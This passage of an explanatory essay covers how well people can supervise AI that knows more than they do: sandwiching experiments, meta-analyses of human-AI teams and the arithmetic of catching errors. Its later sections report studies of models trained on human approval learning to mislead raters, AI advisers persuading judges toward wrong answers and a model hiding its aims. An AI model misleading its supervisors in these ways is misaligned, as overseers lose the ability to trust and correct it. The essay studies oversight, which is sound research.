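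In two later experiments, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question and did not ask about confidence. With AI available, the stakes raised the share of questions people declined from 2% to 8% in one experiment and from 1% to 7% in the other. Accuracy rose from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%, respectively. Where people could choose whether to ask the AI, they asked it less often when money was at stake. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do at the top of many search results. People declined about as rarely as when they had to ask for it, so seeing an answer was enough to discourage them from saying they didn't know.

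## What the results imply for supervising more capable AI

In Bowman and colleagues' first experiment, people using a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working without it. An optimist could argue from this that people will be able to supervise AI that knows more than they do. That argument needs five claims to be true:

1. A non-expert with a specialist's question is in much the same position as someone supervising an AI that surpasses every expert.
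2. People with AI help answer more accurately than the AI alone.
3. They do so by judging what the AI tells them, rather than by supplying knowledge it lacks.
4. Their advantage lasts as AI models improve.
5. It also lasts if a model's errors become more persuasive.

### How much a non-expert resembles a real supervisor

Bowman and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that both people have a capable AI they can't fully trust and no simple way to be sure that any given decision is right.

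Somebody knows the answer to a specialist's question, and the AI has usually learned the relevant facts from people's writing. A good researcher can sometimes find the same facts. Two of Recchia and colleagues' participants got nearly 90% of the questions right using only the web. But if a question is beyond every expert, no textbook contains the answer, and a supervisor has less to check the AI's answer against.

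But companies could employ teams of specialists for weeks, rather than laypeople for seven minutes per question. They could also give the specialists other AI systems as assistants and let them retrain the model or examine its internals.

Expertise may give only limited protection against wrong AI advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better, but their accuracy fell too.

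Some of these differences make real supervision easier than the experiments and others make it harder, so the experiments' scores don't predict how well real supervisors would do. The participants' mistakes may be a better guide to real supervision, since trained radiologists also followed wrong advice.

### Whether assisted people outscore the AI

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, found that on average people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. Where the AI was better alone, as sandwiching requires, the loss was larger (*g* = −0.54). Where people were better alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46).

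Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks that show this contrast clearly, because the AI was equally accurate on both and people used the same interface.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors on the bird photographs, but on the hotel reviews they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, sandwiching experiments, by recruiting non-experts, select the people least able to tell when the AI is wrong.

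Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, using almost entirely different studies. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

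AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only small samples of the work, so individual figures may be wrong. Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person added anything to the AI's answer.

Both meta-analyses mix very different tasks, few of which resemble a specialist's exam question. Comparing a team with the better of its two members is also slightly unfair to the team when the members are about equally good, because the higher score is partly luck. That luck can't explain much of the team's shortfall when the AI is far better than the person. The favourable results on specialists' questions come from Bowman and colleagues' small study and a lead of about one question on Humanity's Last Exam.

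### What happens as the AI improves

When people with AI help outscore the AI, they may be contributing knowledge it lacks. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis partly explains the first experiment's exam results this way. People who know a share *k* of the answers and copy the rest from an AI that is right a share *p* of the time outscore it by (1 − *p*)·*k*, or about 18 percentage points with the first experiment's figures. If the AI is right 96% of the time, the same knowledge adds less than two points.

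Even that assumes people know the answer as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and AI models answered 160 puzzles about the most likely explanation for something. People were right 84.6% of the time when at least three quarters of the models were right, but 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing, when at least three quarters were wrong. In Xu and colleagues' more varied set of questions, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%.

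Judging the AI's claims could in principle still work once people have no more knowledge to add, but it raises the score only if they reject very few right answers. The limit is the earlier condition for beating the AI, (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·(1 − *a*), where *p* is the AI's accuracy, *b* is the share of its errors that people correct, and 1 − *a* is the share of its right answers that they reject.

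| AI-alone accuracy (*p*) | Rejection of right answers at which people only tie with the AI, if they correct every error | The same, if they correct one error in five |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 11% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

In Recchia and colleagues' chatbot experiment, people gave wrong final answers to about 18% of the questions that the AI answered correctly. At that rate, they would score below any AI that was more than about 85% accurate, even if they corrected all its errors.

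People may also check a better AI less carefully. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recruiters who received higher-quality AI evaluations of job applicants read the applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect AI. In that case, *b* falls as *p* rises.

Ordinary people can still answer some questions that AI models get wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right four times out of four, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

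A model that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes at random would get four out of four about 89% of the time, so much of the drop may come from occasional slips. A supervisor can catch slips by asking again and comparing the replies, but a program can do that too.

The more persistent failures were visual, and these made up 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test of visual perception, reports similar weaknesses. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, eight models all failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items in all three attempts. No model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right. A layperson who can't interpret an X-ray could still notice that an AI had miscounted the ribs in it, but only by looking at the picture, which is little help with a faulty argument about property law.

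Some of these gaps are closing. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The benchmark's website used to state that they outperformed every model tested, but the site's makers have since crossed out that claim.

### Why copying gets a good score but supervises nothing

If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person who approves everything it says will score 95%, and few people who think for themselves will do better. But these approvals add no information to the AI's answers. Training the AI on them would reward its errors as much as its right answers. If the AI's accuracy fell to 60%, the person would still approve everything, so the approvals would not reveal the drop.

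If an AI gets 950 of 1,000 two-option questions right, a reviewer who copies every answer scores 950. A more careful reviewer who rejects 30 of the 50 wrong answers, but also 60 of the right ones, scores 920. However, a third of the 90 answers she rejected are wrong, so a specialist who rechecks only those 90 can bring the total to 980. Rechecking 90 of the copier's answers at random would find about four or five errors.

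Accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong is therefore a better measure of supervision than the total score. The reviewer gets 60% of these questions right and the copier gets none. This measure has to be read together with accuracy on the questions the AI gets right, because someone who rejects every answer catches every error.

When the AI is good, *b* is also hard to measure. A model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond gets about eight questions wrong, so the margin of error on one person's *b* could be up to ±35 percentage points. Experimenters can add more wrong answers, but then participants no longer face an AI that is nearly always right.

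Rejecting right answers has real costs when no specialist is available to recheck them. A patient who ignores a correct warning about a burst blood vessel may die of it. How much checking is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer is *L* times as costly as rejecting a right one. Checking then pays, leaving aside the reviewer's time, if

(1 − *p*)·*b*·*L* > *p*·(1 − *a*)

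If an AI is 99% accurate, a reviewer who catches half its errors and rejects 5% of its right answers is worth having only if *L*, the harm of accepting a wrong answer relative to that of rejecting a right one, is more than about ten. It would be better to accept the AI's answer to a trivia question without review, but the same reviewer could be well worth the delays she causes if the AI's instructions could shut down a power station.

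### If the errors become more persuasive

The calculations so far assume that people catch a fixed share of the AI's errors, but training could lower that share. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. This process can reward answers that sound right even when they are wrong.

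In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote computer programs. For the stories, they used one reward model based on people's evaluations of similar arguments and another based on users' general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which stood in for human evaluation.

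Thirty-five freelancers and ten students with programming experience then judged the models' output. The freelancers had three minutes per story question, with the story in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points after the models were trained, while correctness barely changed. People also accepted more of the wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
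|---|---|---|
| Stories, evaluations of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The second change matters because many participants in the chatbot experiments caught the AI's errors by noticing its contradictions.

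The study became a common example of training that accidentally teaches a model to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training program cut the stories so short that roughly 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story. The story model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and sounding convincing was the obvious way to earn more reward.

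Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment that used general preferences, this time with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward went up.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* is a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original team. The team defends its set-up by arguing that cutting long texts is common where computing power is limited, and that real raters often have no time to check long documents.

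The reply has some merit for the raters, since a non-expert judging an answer about virology is a little like a judge who has never seen the story. But the comparison doesn't fit an AI that knows more than its supervisor, because the model hasn't seen the story either. The closest test would give the full story to the model but not to the reward model, and neither team reports one. Such a model could earn approval by being right or by being persuasive, and the published results don't show which it would learn.

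Other evidence suggests that a more capable AI can mislead people more effectively when it argues for a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI advisers argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which lowered the judges' accuracy.

### Judges who can guess what the AI thinks

Assigning the answer at random also conceals which answer the AI favours. Recchia and colleagues point out that real supervisors will often know this or be able to guess it. They call the resulting bias an "implicit consultancy" effect, because the supervisor has in effect consulted the AI before checking begins. A better checking method may not remove the bias if the supervisor starts out inclined to agree with the AI.

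Their example is a supervisor who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' aims. She already knows what the model will say and that it is very capable, and her employer may be hoping for a favourable verdict. So hiding the AI's answer, as the fact-checking study did in its most successful display, would not help.

If an AI has been right on 95% of similar questions, a non-expert can reasonably start out 95% confident in its next answer. She should then reject that answer only if the evidence against it is more than 19 times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right, and she will rarely find evidence that strong. But a track record on surgery or contract law is poor evidence about whether a model is honest about itself, since it could answer every exam question correctly and still misreport its aims.

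Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any new method of supervision with open consultancy. As of 2025, they knew of no published test in which a method had outperformed open consultancy with human judges and a leading modern AI. They also suggest showing some judges the AI's answer before the checking begins, to see whether a method still works despite the bias this creates.

### A test bed that depends on experts

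Bowman and colleagues claimed less than the optimist does. They said they had shown that researchers can study supervision with existing models and questions, and they listed six reasons why their results did not validate talking to a chatbot as a supervision method. One was that a model may contain knowledge that conversation doesn't draw out. They suggested that better incentives, or tools for examining a model's inner workings, could recover some of it. The later failures of simple methods don't refute their claim, because researchers discovered those failures by running the kind of experiment they recommended.

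Sandwiching is now difficult because it needs experts who know more than the AI. Once the AI knows more than they do, a disagreement between the AI and the answer key may mean the key is wrong.

Reference answers written by experts are already sometimes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or made no physical sense. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 107 medical questions on which all twelve AI models were marked wrong. In one, every model chose to assess the patient and summon help, but the reference answer was to check the pulse. Another referred to a figure that was missing from the dataset. No clinician has judged whether the reference answers to these medical questions are correct, so some of the questions may simply be hard.

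Even a few such errors in the answer key can ruin the most important measurement. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the key is wrong on 30 others that the AI answers correctly. The AI then appears to have made 50 errors. A perfect supervisor rejects the 20 real errors and accepts the 30 right answers, so her measured *b* is only 40%. A supervisor who rejected all 50 answers would score higher.

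Researchers can keep the experts ahead of non-experts with AI help by using older models or by hiding information from participants. Either choice makes it less certain that the results apply to the most capable AI. Supervisors also need evidence that a method is reliable before they can use it without experts.

### Answers that a machine can check

In some fields, most clearly mathematics, a machine can check an answer that no person could. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a program confirms that each step follows from fixed rules. An AI can't get a faulty step accepted by arguing persuasively for it. Kelly and colleagues mention two examples from 2026: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann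 hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one they care about. That takes some expertise, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and nobody has to judge whether the proof is convincing.

Software is easier to check than legal advice, but tests offer weaker protection than proofs because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a program passed every test its human evaluator wrote but only 27% of the tests in the original dataset. Most of the questions in this field's experiments cannot be checked mechanically, such as whether a deed creates a negative covenant or whether a patient's headache needs an ambulance.

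Mechanical checking could also supply an answer key for sandwiching experiments as experts become less able to provide one. Researchers could show people an AI's ordinary prose arguments for mathematical claims, some true and some subtly false, and score their judgements against machine-checked proofs and disproofs. The key would stay reliable even if the AI surpassed every mathematician. The experiment would only measure how well people judge mathematical arguments, so researchers would still need to test whether the same people are as good at judging arguments about a diagnosis or a contract.
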